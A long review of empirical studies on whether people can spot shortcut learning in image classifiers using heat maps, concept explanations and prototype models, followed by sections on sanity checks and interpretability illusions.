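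For TCAV, Adebayo and colleagues used as concepts the parts of the hand that radiologists look at, such as the wrist and finger joints, which a radiologist marked in 325 pictures per concept. When the researchers also supplied the shortcut as a concept, TCAV revealed the flawed models' use of the tag and the stripes, but not the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When they looked only at the anatomical concepts, the scores of the flawed and sound models did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence that the scores were alike, but the result makes sense because TCAV tests each concept separately, so the score for "wrist" need not change when the network also uses a tag.

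ACE finds concepts without anybody suggesting them, but Adebayo and colleagues found that its first step, which cuts pictures into patches, usually failed to isolate their shortcuts. It separated the tag from its surroundings in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. A larger patch could still contain the tag, but the user would see it together with part of a hand. This is a serious limitation for ConceptExplainer, whose concepts all come from ACE.

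The study also tested influence functions, which rank the training pictures by how much each affects the model's error on a given picture. If the given picture has a tag and the model is flawed, more of the top-ranked training pictures also have tags. But the user has to start from a tagged picture and notice what the results have in common.

### Whether people rejected the flawed models

About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before, and 74% had interacted with one. Fifty-one were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The experimenters told one of two randomly assigned groups about possible shortcuts.

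Adebayo and colleagues report these median ratings, with asterisks marking statistically significant results. One of their tests compared the ratings for each type of explanation with those for predictions alone.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
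| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential training pictures | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants gave the flawed model a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale, with every type of explanation, so they did not conclusively reject it. With a warning, they rejected it only when they had TCAV explanations.

The paper concludes that none of the methods was effective for participants who had not been warned, which is a little harsher than the table justifies. People who saw only predictions gave both models a 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the flawed model one point below the sound one, so these explanations helped somewhat even without a warning. But a hospital might well still use a model that received a middling rating. People who saw influential training pictures became more doubtful about both models but were no better at telling them apart.

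With TCAV, the warning lowered the flawed model's median rating from 3 to 2, but it also lowered the sound model's from 4 to 3, so the gap between them stayed at one point. The warning may have made people more suspicious in general without making them any better at telling the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, since two groups can have the same median and quite different ratings. Medians can also be erratic, as when warned participants who saw only predictions rated the flawed model higher than the sound one.

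Participants in an earlier experiment had firmer doubts about a classifier with a more obvious shortcut. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) used training pictures in which each of ten dog breeds had its own background. Every Great Pyrenees stood in snow, for example, and every pug on a highway. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sold the classifier, and saw pictures, predictions and heat maps for four breeds at a time.

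With SmoothGrad, the average rating was 3.77 for the sound model and 1.98 for the flawed one. With plain gradients, the same calculation without the added noise, the averages were 3.88 and 2.35. But with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients as the picture fades in from black, participants rated the flawed model slightly higher than the sound one, at 3.05 against 2.81. For each type of heat map, most participants said the flawed model's map did not highlight the part they expected. Even so, their ratings varied widely, and some recommended the flawed model.

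Adebayo and colleagues also included models with other faults, such as one trained on random labels. Participants rejected these more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. They could not spot the model that relied on backgrounds this way, because the researchers showed its results on pictures with the matching backgrounds, where it gets the breed right.

The heat maps did show the flaw, at least in a separate, simpler test. The researchers trained a classifier on birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo, and it identified the backgrounds with 97% accuracy in pictures without an animal. They compared the heat maps with a reference map of the background alone, and the similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 across 15 methods. So people may see that a model relies on the wrong part of an image and still hesitate to reject it.

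With SmoothGrad, the median for the flawed model was 2 in the 2020 study and 3 in the 2022 study. The 2020 study used a large background that was easy to name, and its participants had more experience with machine learning. Either difference could explain why the medians differ.

### Learning a classifier's rule from heat maps

A rating does not show whether people understand what a model does. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested understanding by asking people to predict a classifier's answers. They recruited 1,150 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. After excluding uncooperative participants, they had about 240 for each of three tasks.

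In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures and the classifier's answers, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. The new pictures had no heat maps, so participants could not get the answer from the explanation. To control for the possibility that any heat map makes people pay more attention, one group saw heat maps that were unrelated to the classifier and only marked eye-catching parts of the picture.

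The first task used a husky and wolf classifier that relied on the background. Colin and colleagues chose pictures so that the classifier was wrong about half of them, and anyone who simply named the animal would score 50%. The second task was to learn how a classifier tells two families of leaves apart, which is hard for people who are not botanists. In the third, an ordinary ImageNet classifier had to distinguish red foxes from kit foxes. It often confused the two, and again half of its answers were wrong. This is how often participants predicted the answer correctly in the last round:

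| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |

Grad-CAM combines the activations of a late layer into a coarse map, and occlusion covers parts of the picture to see which ones matter. Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation for the huskies and wolves. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were among the methods that helped with the leaves, but no method helped with the foxes.

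The husky result is good evidence that crowd workers can learn which shortcut a classifier uses from heat maps after seeing only 15 pictures. Unlike the 2016 study, this experiment had separate groups with and without explanations. But participants did not have to decide whether the background was a bad reason, and the experiment did not include a sound classifier, so it could not show whether they would wrongly reject one.

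Colin and colleagues attribute the difference between the husky and fox tasks to a limit of heat maps, which show where the important pixels are but not what about them matters. If a husky classifier's map covers the snow, the user needs to know little more than the location, because snow looks nothing like grass. If a fox classifier's map covers the ears in both species, the user still has to work out whether the network uses their shape, size or colour.

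To test this idea, the researchers estimated how alike the highlighted regions of the two categories would look to a person. The more alike the regions looked, the less useful the heat maps were, and the regions for the foxes were very similar. The results fit the idea well, but they depend heavily on differences between only three tasks. The fox task may also have had no simple rule to find, since Colin and colleagues had not planted a shortcut and had chosen these foxes because the network confused them.

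Faithfulness did not explain the pattern. The researchers measured it with a common test that removes the pixels a heat map ranks highest and records how far the category's score drops. Methods that did well on this test were, if anything, slightly less useful to people.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, found similar difficulties with dogs. They showed 320 lay participants a picture with an ImageNet classifier's prediction and confidence, and asked whether the prediction was correct. Some participants also saw a heat map, while others saw the three training pictures of the predicted category that the network treated as most similar. For everyday objects and animals, accuracy was 72.4% with the confidence figure alone, 72.6% with Grad-CAM heat maps and 76.1% with the similar pictures. For dog breeds, the corresponding figures were 61.7%,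 60.6% and 57.2%. The similar pictures helped people judge everyday things but misled them about dogs, probably because many breeds look alike to someone who doesn't know them.

In this study people judged whether a prediction was right, not whether the model had a good reason for it, so the study provides little evidence about shortcuts. It does include a useful control, a heat map from separate software that marks the main object in any picture without using the classifier. People working with heat maps, including this one, outperformed the classifier alone by about 6 to 8 percentage points on unaltered pictures of everyday things. A heat map can evidently help people look at a picture without giving them any information about the model.

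### When people know what to look for

If heat maps fail because they show only where the important pixels are, also showing what feature the model detected there should help. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that shows both and tests it with a planted shortcut.

Their starting point is an existing method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a category's score back through the network. If unit *i* contributes *z*ᵢⱼ to the total input *z*ⱼ of unit *j*, then it receives

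*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) · *R*ⱼ

where *R*ⱼ is the share of the score that unit *j* received. The shares that reach the pixels form a heat map. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) follows the same rule but passes on only what flows through one chosen channel, such as a channel for fur. This gives each concept its own heat map. The user also sees parts of other pictures in which that channel contributed most to a prediction, which suggests what the channel responds to.

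For the experiment, Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the picture. They recruited crowd workers, 25 for each of five explanation methods, who did not need any background in AI. The participants saw explanations of both classifiers for pictures with the border, and said whether the border had affected the prediction. The paper gives these results for three of the methods, from which one can calculate *d*′:

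| Method | Hits | False alarms | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 27.4% | 1.83 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 47.4% | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 50.3% | 0.09 |

This is the strongest evidence here that people without training in AI can use an explanation to detect a shortcut. The study also included a classifier without the flaw, so CRP's advantage can't be due only to participants suspecting every model. Participants found CRP the least clear of the five methods. Those who used Integrated Gradients were the most confident in their answers, at about 77%, although their accuracy was close to chance.

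However, the participants knew about the border before they started, and it was in every picture. They only had to answer a yes-or-no question about one conspicuous feature. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that knowing about the border in advance may have affected the results, and that future work should examine this effect separately. Even with this help, participants using CRP wrongly blamed the border for more than a quarter of the sound classifier's predictions.

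### Evidence that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the three measures in the 2022 study are very hard to interpret. The measures use different units for different kinds of explanation, so they can't be used to compare a heat map with a list of concepts. They also have no built-in baseline for an explanation that contains no information. Cardozo and colleagues made ideal heat maps for a simple task, and others that were pure noise. The ideal maps scored 1.000 for known shortcuts and the noise scored 0.965. The example shows that a heat map with no information can score high, though it may exaggerate the problem, since the heat maps for X-rays and dogs had a much wider range of scores.

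Their alternative is to train a second classifier, here called the detector, to tell from an explanation whether a model is flawed. For each shortcut, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the detector on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations of the remaining 30 of each. The explanation method's score is the detector's accuracy, and 50% is no better than guessing.

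All the methods did better than that. On one set of shapes, the detector was right about 99% to 100% of the time from heat maps made with Integrated Gradients, and 57% to 72% of the time from concepts, which were produced by a method other than TCAV. The detector could identify flawed models from heat maps even when the pictures had no shortcut and belonged to a category that had never appeared with it. Cardozo and colleagues could not find anything in these maps that a person would recognise as a warning sign.

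The reply weakens one of the 2022 study's arguments, that similar-looking heat maps contain no evidence of an unknown shortcut. It does not affect the study's result with people, because Cardozo and colleagues tested no human users and describe the information as often imperceptible to them. The detector also had an advantage that users lack. Although nobody had named the shortcut for it, it had learned from explanations of 70 models with exactly that shortcut, along with the correct verdicts, whereas somebody checking a new model has one set of explanations and no verdicts.

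### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made more progress on finding unknown shortcuts automatically than on showing that people can spot them. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent lists hypotheses about a classifier's biases, for example that it prefers white dogs. The agent then writes and runs code to test them, and finally describes the bias.

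*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) presents a method that needs only a set of pictures with ordinary category labels. It calculates how the model's activations would have to change to correct its mistakes. A shortcut concept tends to become stronger when the correction adds a missed category and weaker when it removes a wrong one. For example, a classifier that relies on water to recognise seabirds misses a seabird on land, and "adding water" would correct the mistake. The method recovered the known shortcuts in two standard datasets, one of coloured digits and one of birds on land or water. In a third dataset, of celebrity photographs, the concepts it found only partly matched the expected one, gender.

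In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) use software that extracts the moments of a recording that explain a classifier's decisions. Several audio language models describe these moments, and another language model lists the concepts that recur. A person then makes the final judgement by checking the list for possible shortcuts. Bolaños and colleagues tested the system on sets of recordings with and without a misleading correlation.

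Such lists could reveal a shortcut that users didn't know about, which would make their situation more like that of the CRP participants, who knew about the border in advance. But a list can also contain harmless concepts, and users have to pick out the shortcut from among them.

*DEXTER* (2025) did involve people and a planted flaw. Its software writes reports about a classifier, and the researchers trained two versions of a classifier, one with a gender bias and one without. Participants read reports on both and rated from 1 to 5 how well each reflected the presence or absence of bias. This tests whether a report conveys a bias that readers have been told to consider, so it is closer to the black-border experiment than to the test of unwarned participants in the 2022 study. To learn whether automatic searches help unwarned people, researchers could repeat the 2022 study with written lists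 of suspected shortcuts instead of heat maps, and include models without a flaw, whose lists contain only harmless concepts.

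## How people interpret concept images and concept lists

A list of suspected shortcuts names each shortcut, but many concept displays, including ConceptExplainer's, show only examples, and users must work out what the examples have in common.

### What stays the same and what varies

The usual way to read such examples is to assume that the model uses the features they share and does not use the features that vary. This follows from how the software selects pictures, which is by finding ones that produce similar activations in the network. If the background has no effect on those activations, pictures with many different backgrounds can qualify, and the display will probably include several. If the background does have an effect, pictures with the wrong one are excluded, and the same scene keeps appearing.

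Suppose a network labels a photograph of someone beside a railway track "dangerous", and the display explains this with five other photographs. In all five, a person is within a metre of the track, but some are walking and others are sitting. The user can infer that the network uses distance and ignores what the person is doing. If the same signal box also appears in all five, the network may be using the scenery too. The user has to notice the signal box and recognise that its repetition is a bad sign, because it doesn't affect whether the person is in danger.

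A feature can also repeat because it is common. If half the photographs in the collection show gravel, five chosen at random will all show it about 3% of the time; if 90% do, about 59% of the time. It therefore helps to look through the category's pictures first, as some participants in the ConceptExplainer study did.

The features that a channel's example pictures share also depend on how the software ranks the pictures. Achtibat and colleagues compared ranking them by how active the channel was with ranking them by how much it contributed to a prediction. They tried both methods on a picture of a safe with a watermark across it. For the channels that responded to the watermark, the pictures with the highest activation suggested that the channels detected white strokes. The pictures with the largest contributions showed white strokes in written characters, which pointed much more clearly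 to the watermark. One of these channels also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so a user who saw only its puma examples would have no reason to suspect a watermark.

Examples may also fail to show whether a feature counts for or against a category. In the same network, several channels responded to some kind of button. The channels for round buttons raised the score for "remote control" and lowered it for "laptop", while one for keyboard layouts did the reverse.

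### Variation that people count as a fault

In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Müller (2025) tested whether people recognise useful variation. The 33 participants, from a German university's participant pool, judged an AI that classified railway scenes as dangerous or not. The AI was not real. Müller made up its decisions and assembled the concept images by hand to control exactly what repeated.

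In each of 60 trials, participants said whether the AI's decision was correct. They then saw five snippets from other pictures, described as what the AI had seen, and rated from 0 to 100 how well it had done its job. For a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, the five types of concept and their ratings across all scenes were:

| Concept | What the snippets show | Average rating | Participant agreed with "dangerous" | Participant disagreed with "dangerous" |
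|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on the tracks | 62.8 | 90.8 | 40.7 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on the tracks | 54.8 | 78.5 | 38.5 |
| Wrong action | People standing on the tracks | 56.6 | 81.3 | 37.4 |
| Wrong relation | People walking in various places | 39.9 | 65.9 | 21.7 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 | 44.3 | 18.3 |

Participants rated the generalisation about the same as the wrong action, even though the wrong action suggests that the AI mistakes walking for standing. Müller had expected them to rate the generalisation as highly as the precise concept, since it suggests that the AI has identified what matters, being on the tracks. Participants were much more sensitive to errors about where people were.

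One explanation is that participants did not pay attention to actions, which they mentioned in only 37% of their names for the generalisations. But when they explained their ratings, some commented on how varied the snippets were, nearly always as a criticism. Participants complained that concepts were not precise enough, never that they were too precise. They may have thought the AI's task was to find the most similar pictures possible.

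Their ratings were not necessarily mistaken, because what a person is doing can affect the danger. Someone walking may leave the tracks sooner than someone sitting on them. A clearer test would use a feature unrelated to danger.

### How agreement affects the rating

People's ratings depended strongly on whether they agreed with the AI's decision, as the last two columns of the table show. When the AI classified a scene as dangerous and participants agreed, they gave it an average of 44.3 even if its concept was only clothing, compared with 40.7 when they disagreed, even if its concept was precise. The pattern was the same for "not dangerous" decisions, with averages of 50.5 and 33.1.

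The instructions let participants decide how to combine the decision and the concept in their rating. They mentioned the decision in 74% of their explanations and the concept in 88%. But a rating that mixes the two is a poor measure of whether someone has noticed a bad reason. A model that relies on a shortcut is usually right on familiar pictures, so its users will mostly agree with it. In these experiments, people gave high ratings when they agreed with the model.

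### The repeated background

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) added a clearly irrelevant feature, the background. Their 59 participants, aged 19 to 61, also came from the university's pool. They again rated a simulated AI's performance from 0 to 100, this time over 128 trials with five concept images each.

The researchers controlled four features: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction the person faced, their action and the background. Each feature matched the classified picture either in all five concept images or in only two or three. This gave 16 combinations, so the researchers could measure the effect of each feature separately.

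| Feature | Average rating when the same | Average rating when varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

Participants preferred the three relevant features to stay the same, and the differences in ratings followed the order of relevance the researchers had expected. The difference for the background was not statistically significant, although someone applying the sameness rule correctly would have given lower ratings when the background repeated.

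An average difference close to zero could come from two groups with opposite preferences, so Müller and Klausing also compared each participant's two ratings. For 40 of the 59 participants (68%), the ratings differed by less than five points. Another 14 (24%) preferred the repeated background, and five (8%) preferred variation.

The instruction video had warned participants, using the example of recognising a dog, that concept images can be too similar and that the AI may then fail on other pictures. This makes it less likely that they had never heard of the problem, although they may not have connected a warning about dogs with railway scenes.

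Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have asked which features are important for danger, which is easier to answer than which features the AI had used. The background is not important for danger, so they ignored it. Someone who reasons this way would overlook a shortcut because they know it is irrelevant to danger.

People even preferred the repeated background when distance varied and action stayed the same, whether or not direction also varied. The researchers conclude that participants may reward an AI for learning shortcuts, perhaps because they want at least something to match. This conclusion is less secure than the finding of general indifference because it depends on complicated interactions that were only just statistically significant. Participants also showed no significant preference when distance, direction and action all varied and only the background repeated,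 which is the experiment's clearest example of a shortcut.

The study has other limits. The AI was simulated, the pictures were still photographs, and the participants were not experts in railways or AI. Nobody asked them whether the AI relied on the background or whether they would reject it for doing so. A participant could have noticed the problem and still given a high rating because the decision was correct. Treating the background as irrelevant was also the researchers' judgement. Train drivers do use their surroundings to assess danger, but these photographs all came from one railway testing site, where the backgrounds differed only superficially.

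### Why a watermark is easier to catch

People have done better in some experiments with planted shortcuts, such as the black border that crowd workers had to look for. Müller and Klausing point out that explanations in earlier studies usually presented one feature at a time. A watermark fits in a small patch, so a user who sees the patch has all the evidence. Most people also know that a watermark has nothing to do with the object in the picture.

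Distance from the tracks can't be isolated in an image patch, because it is a relation between a person and the tracks. A useful example has to show both, along with the person's posture and whatever is behind them. The user has to follow all these features across five pictures and notice which ones never change, because no single picture looks wrong if the classifier is using the scenery as a shortcut.

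The clothing concepts in Müller's experiment seem to support this, since they left out the tracks and got the lowest ratings. But participants mentioned surface features such as clothing in only 42% of their names for these concepts, and some just wrote "person". Participants may have rated the AI lower because the tracks were missing, without noticing that the clothes were alike.

In this experiment, the same background appeared in every picture. Repetition would usually be harder to spot in practice, because a real network might rely on something broader, such as countryside or sunny weather. The five examples would then show different places, and the user would have to think of "sunny" as a possible common feature.

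### When people and models see different similarities

The sameness rule also assumes that people see the same similarities as the network. Researchers can test this directly with prototype-based classifiers, which learn small patches of training pictures, called prototypes, and compare parts of a new picture with them. ProtoPNet gives each match a similarity score and predicts the category with the highest weighted total. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether that step's prototype is present in the picture.

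In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested these two models and two heat-map methods in 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each. On average, participants rated their experience with machine learning between "have heard about" and "know the basics". For the prototype models, which identified 200 bird species, participants rated how similar the matched patches looked.

Their ratings barely correlated with ProtoTree's scores (0.06), and the researchers found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype models, reproduces a ProtoTree example with scores between 0.960 and 0.993 for patches that may look quite different to a person. The review describes the gap between human and model similarity as unresolved.

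Participants also had trouble using the explanations to judge predictions:

| | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that participants believed | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that participants believed | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct prediction from four (chance is 25%) | 54.5% | 33.8% |

With ProtoTree, participants believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. Misunderstanding decision trees probably doesn't explain this, since they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple tree correctly. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how much the explanations caused participants to believe wrong predictions.

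Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, objected to parts of this design. People may interpret the points on a rating scale differently, and the rectangles that usually mark a prototype can include areas that the model hardly used. In their own study, they outlined the most active region more precisely and, instead of using a scale, asked crowd workers which of two pairs of patches was more alike, with "both" and "none" as further options. The study covered six prototype models and ACE, the method that supplies ConceptExplainer's concepts.

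In a separate task, people accepted 52% to 95% of each method's individual patches as showing a relevant part of the bird, car or animal. But they accepted only 31% to 43% of the matched pairs as similar. TesNet scored highest on both measures, with 95% and 43%. People can therefore find a patch meaningful on its own without finding it similar to the patch it was matched with.

ACE scored lowest for similarity, at 31%, although the two patches in each pair came from the same concept. People in the original ACE study had nearly always picked the odd one out, but that can be easy even when the others are only loosely alike. ConceptExplainer users have no odd one out for comparison and have to say what the patches share.

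Davoodi and colleagues also found that people can follow a model's final step without seeing these similarities. Participants saw a picture's ten most active prototypes, each with a category number and a confidence figure, and guessed which category the model had chosen. They were right 96% of the time for ProtoPNet, but they may have just picked the category number that appeared most often and with the highest confidence.

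### Reading a list of named concepts

With written concepts, users don't have to work out what several pictures have in common. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, studied how people judge the lists of concepts from which concept bottleneck models compute their labels. They recruited 50 non-experts online and gave each of them 30 cases from a set of 100 bird pictures and eight models. A typical list included "bill colour red" and "breast colour grey", each with a number showing how much it contributed and a colour showing whether it supported or opposed the model's answer. Participants used the concepts to judge whether the model had classified the bird correctly, on a scale from −2 ("I'm almost sure it's WRONG") to 2 ("I'm almost sure it's RIGHT").

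The researchers compared each model's average rating, which they call trust, with three properties:

- Accuracy (*A*) is the share of birds that the model classifies correctly.
- Precision (*P*) is the share of the concepts it lists that human annotators also marked as present.
- Sparsity (*S*) is the share of all available concepts that it leaves out of the list.

They combine these into a single measure, which they call Clarity:

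Clarity = 3 / (1/*A* + 1/*P* + 1/*S*)

Clarity is the harmonic mean of accuracy, sparsity and precision, so it is low if any one of the three is low. One of the paper's models had an accuracy of 0.832 and a sparsity of 0.837, but a precision of only 0.153, so its Clarity was about 0.34. Another was less accurate, at 0.775, but had a precision of 0.538 and a sparsity of 0.966, which gives a Clarity of 0.72. For a picture of a cactus wren, a model of the first kind listed 27 concepts, two of them correct, while one of the second kind listed 12, six of them correct.

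Trust correlated with Clarity (0.97) and with precision alone (0.94), but its correlation with accuracy (−0.47) was not statistically significant. Participants were supposed to judge whether the classification was correct, but their answers depended mainly on whether the concepts were correct.

With only eight models, the difference between 0.97 and 0.94 is too small to show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does. The models were also of two types. Those that had learned the concepts from human labels had an average trust of 0.79, while those that took their concept values from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, averaged −0.03. The gap between the two types may account for much of both correlations.

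People who distrust an accurate model because its concepts are wrong can misidentify a particular bird. Their distrust is sensible if they are judging whether the model's reasons are sound, because a red bill is no reason to name a species if the bird's bill is black. But precision measures only whether a concept is present in the picture. If a model recognised seabirds by the water behind them, "water" would be a correct concept for most of its pictures and would raise its precision. The bird study could not show whether people would object to this, because all the concepts on its lists described the bird itself.

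## Why a clear explanation can misdescribe the model

A user who reads a display correctly can still misunderstand the model, because the display itself may be wrong. The procedures that produce heat maps, concept images and concept lists all rely on assumptions, and the results can look just as clear when those assumptions fail. A careful user could spot some of these failures, but detecting others requires a second model, a second dataset or an experiment.

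### Heat maps that follow the picture

A program can trace a bird in an image without any classifier, so a heat map that traces the bird may not explain why a classifier predicted "bird", even if it looks like a good explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sudden changes in brightness. Some of the heat maps looked strikingly similar to that output.

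They proposed two tests of whether a heat map depends on the model at all:

- In the model test, they replace the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down until nothing learned remains. At each stage they make a new heat map of the same picture.
- In the data test, they shuffle the labels of the training pictures and train a second network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. On new pictures this network does no better than guessing. They compare its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

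If a heat map describes what the network has learned, it should change a lot in both tests. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. In the model test, the maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird's shape remained visible after the researchers randomised several groups of layers, but many pixels switched between counting for the class and counting against it.

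Part of the reason is that some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value. In a simple model that adds up weighted pixels, a pixel's importance is then its weight times its brightness. Here are invented numbers for four pixels of a white digit on a black background:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Trained weight | 3 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
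| Importance in the trained model | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Random weight | 1 | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| Importance in the random model | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −1.6 |

The two models have nothing in common, but both maps leave the black pixels blank and colour the bright ones. If the display shows only the size of each pixel's importance and not its sign, the user sees a digit in both maps.

In the 2022 experiments with planted shortcuts, guided backpropagation had the worst false-alarm result for the hospital tag. Sensitivity to edges may also explain this, because a tag has sharp edges whether or not the model uses it.

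Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object to these tests in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, arguing that the choice of pictures can make a good method fail. In the usual collection of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in each picture, so a correct map of the trained network would highlight it, and an untrained network may respond to it too. They therefore made pictures with two objects, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only one object determined the label. In their examples, using either plain gradients or guided backpropagation, the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while the untrained network's maps highlighted both objects.

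Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the model test rewards noise. A common measure of how alike two maps look includes the factor

(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a small area, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero, which counts as a perfect result. Plain gradients are noisy, and this helps them to pass.

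Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the last layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the early layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, later layers cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. When they blurred parts of the picture and measured how the prediction changed, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients, the reverse of their order in the model test.

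The objections are good reasons not to rank methods by these tests, but they matter less to someone looking at a particular heat map. If an untrained network would produce the same map of the same picture, the map is no evidence of what the trained network has learned, even if it happens to be right. Researchers now draw more limited conclusions from the model test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing it as necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as one diagnostic among others. In the latter paper, the SplitLRP method produced almost identical maps (similarity of about 0.99) after the researchers randomised the network's last three layers.

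A user cannot detect this problem from one heat map. A map that outlines everything in the picture gives the user reason to suspect it, but a map that neatly outlines the only animal could have the same problem. A tool could help by showing an untrained network's map next to the trained network's map.

### Labels that fit only the examples on the screen

Concept images have a similar weakness. People name a concept by looking at the examples that activate it most, and those examples come from one collection. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that this can go badly wrong in BERT, an early language model from Google. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron.

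Neuron 221 seemed to respond to a clear but different pattern in each of three text collections. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had seen only one collection would have given the neuron a sensible name that didn't fit the others.

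The researchers then labelled sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or a random selection. Two people looked at each set:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The second row shows an even more worrying problem with interpreting concepts this way. A direction that the researchers picked at random looked as meaningful as a neuron, so a clear pattern in the top examples is hardly evidence that the model uses the direction for anything.

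Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the model's activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different part of the space for each collection. Second, sentences close together in this space tend to have similar meanings, which gives every set of top examples a theme. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

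They also found evidence that some directions have a stable meaning across collections. But the top ten sentences are a poor way to find these directions, because a sentence contains many things besides the one that activates the neuron.

The label chosen for a neuron can also change the verdict on a model. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One neuron makes the model choose masculine words in Spanish. The examples that activate it fit both the label "doctor", which would mean that the model infers gender from profession, and the label "male", which would be harmless. Only sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs could show which label is right, and the training data contains none.

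ConceptExplainer's users face the same difficulty with images. They name each concept by looking at patches that all come from pictures of one category. If every snowy patch comes from a picture of a wolf, a user can't tell whether the concept covers snow in general, pale backgrounds or something specific to those photographs.

Some tools, such as Summit, also show feature visualisations, which are computer-generated pictures designed to activate part of a network as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes these pictures the way it processes photographs. They used Inception-V1, the network that both Summit and ConceptExplainer examine. For each category, they generated a picture that strongly activated the corresponding unit in the last layer, then compared the activations it produced in every earlier layer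 with those produced by real photographs.

On a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories, the generated pictures scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, a generated cat was about as similar to photographs of real cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network therefore gives the generated picture a high "cat" score largely through different processing than it uses for real cats, and studying the picture may reveal little about how the network recognises them.

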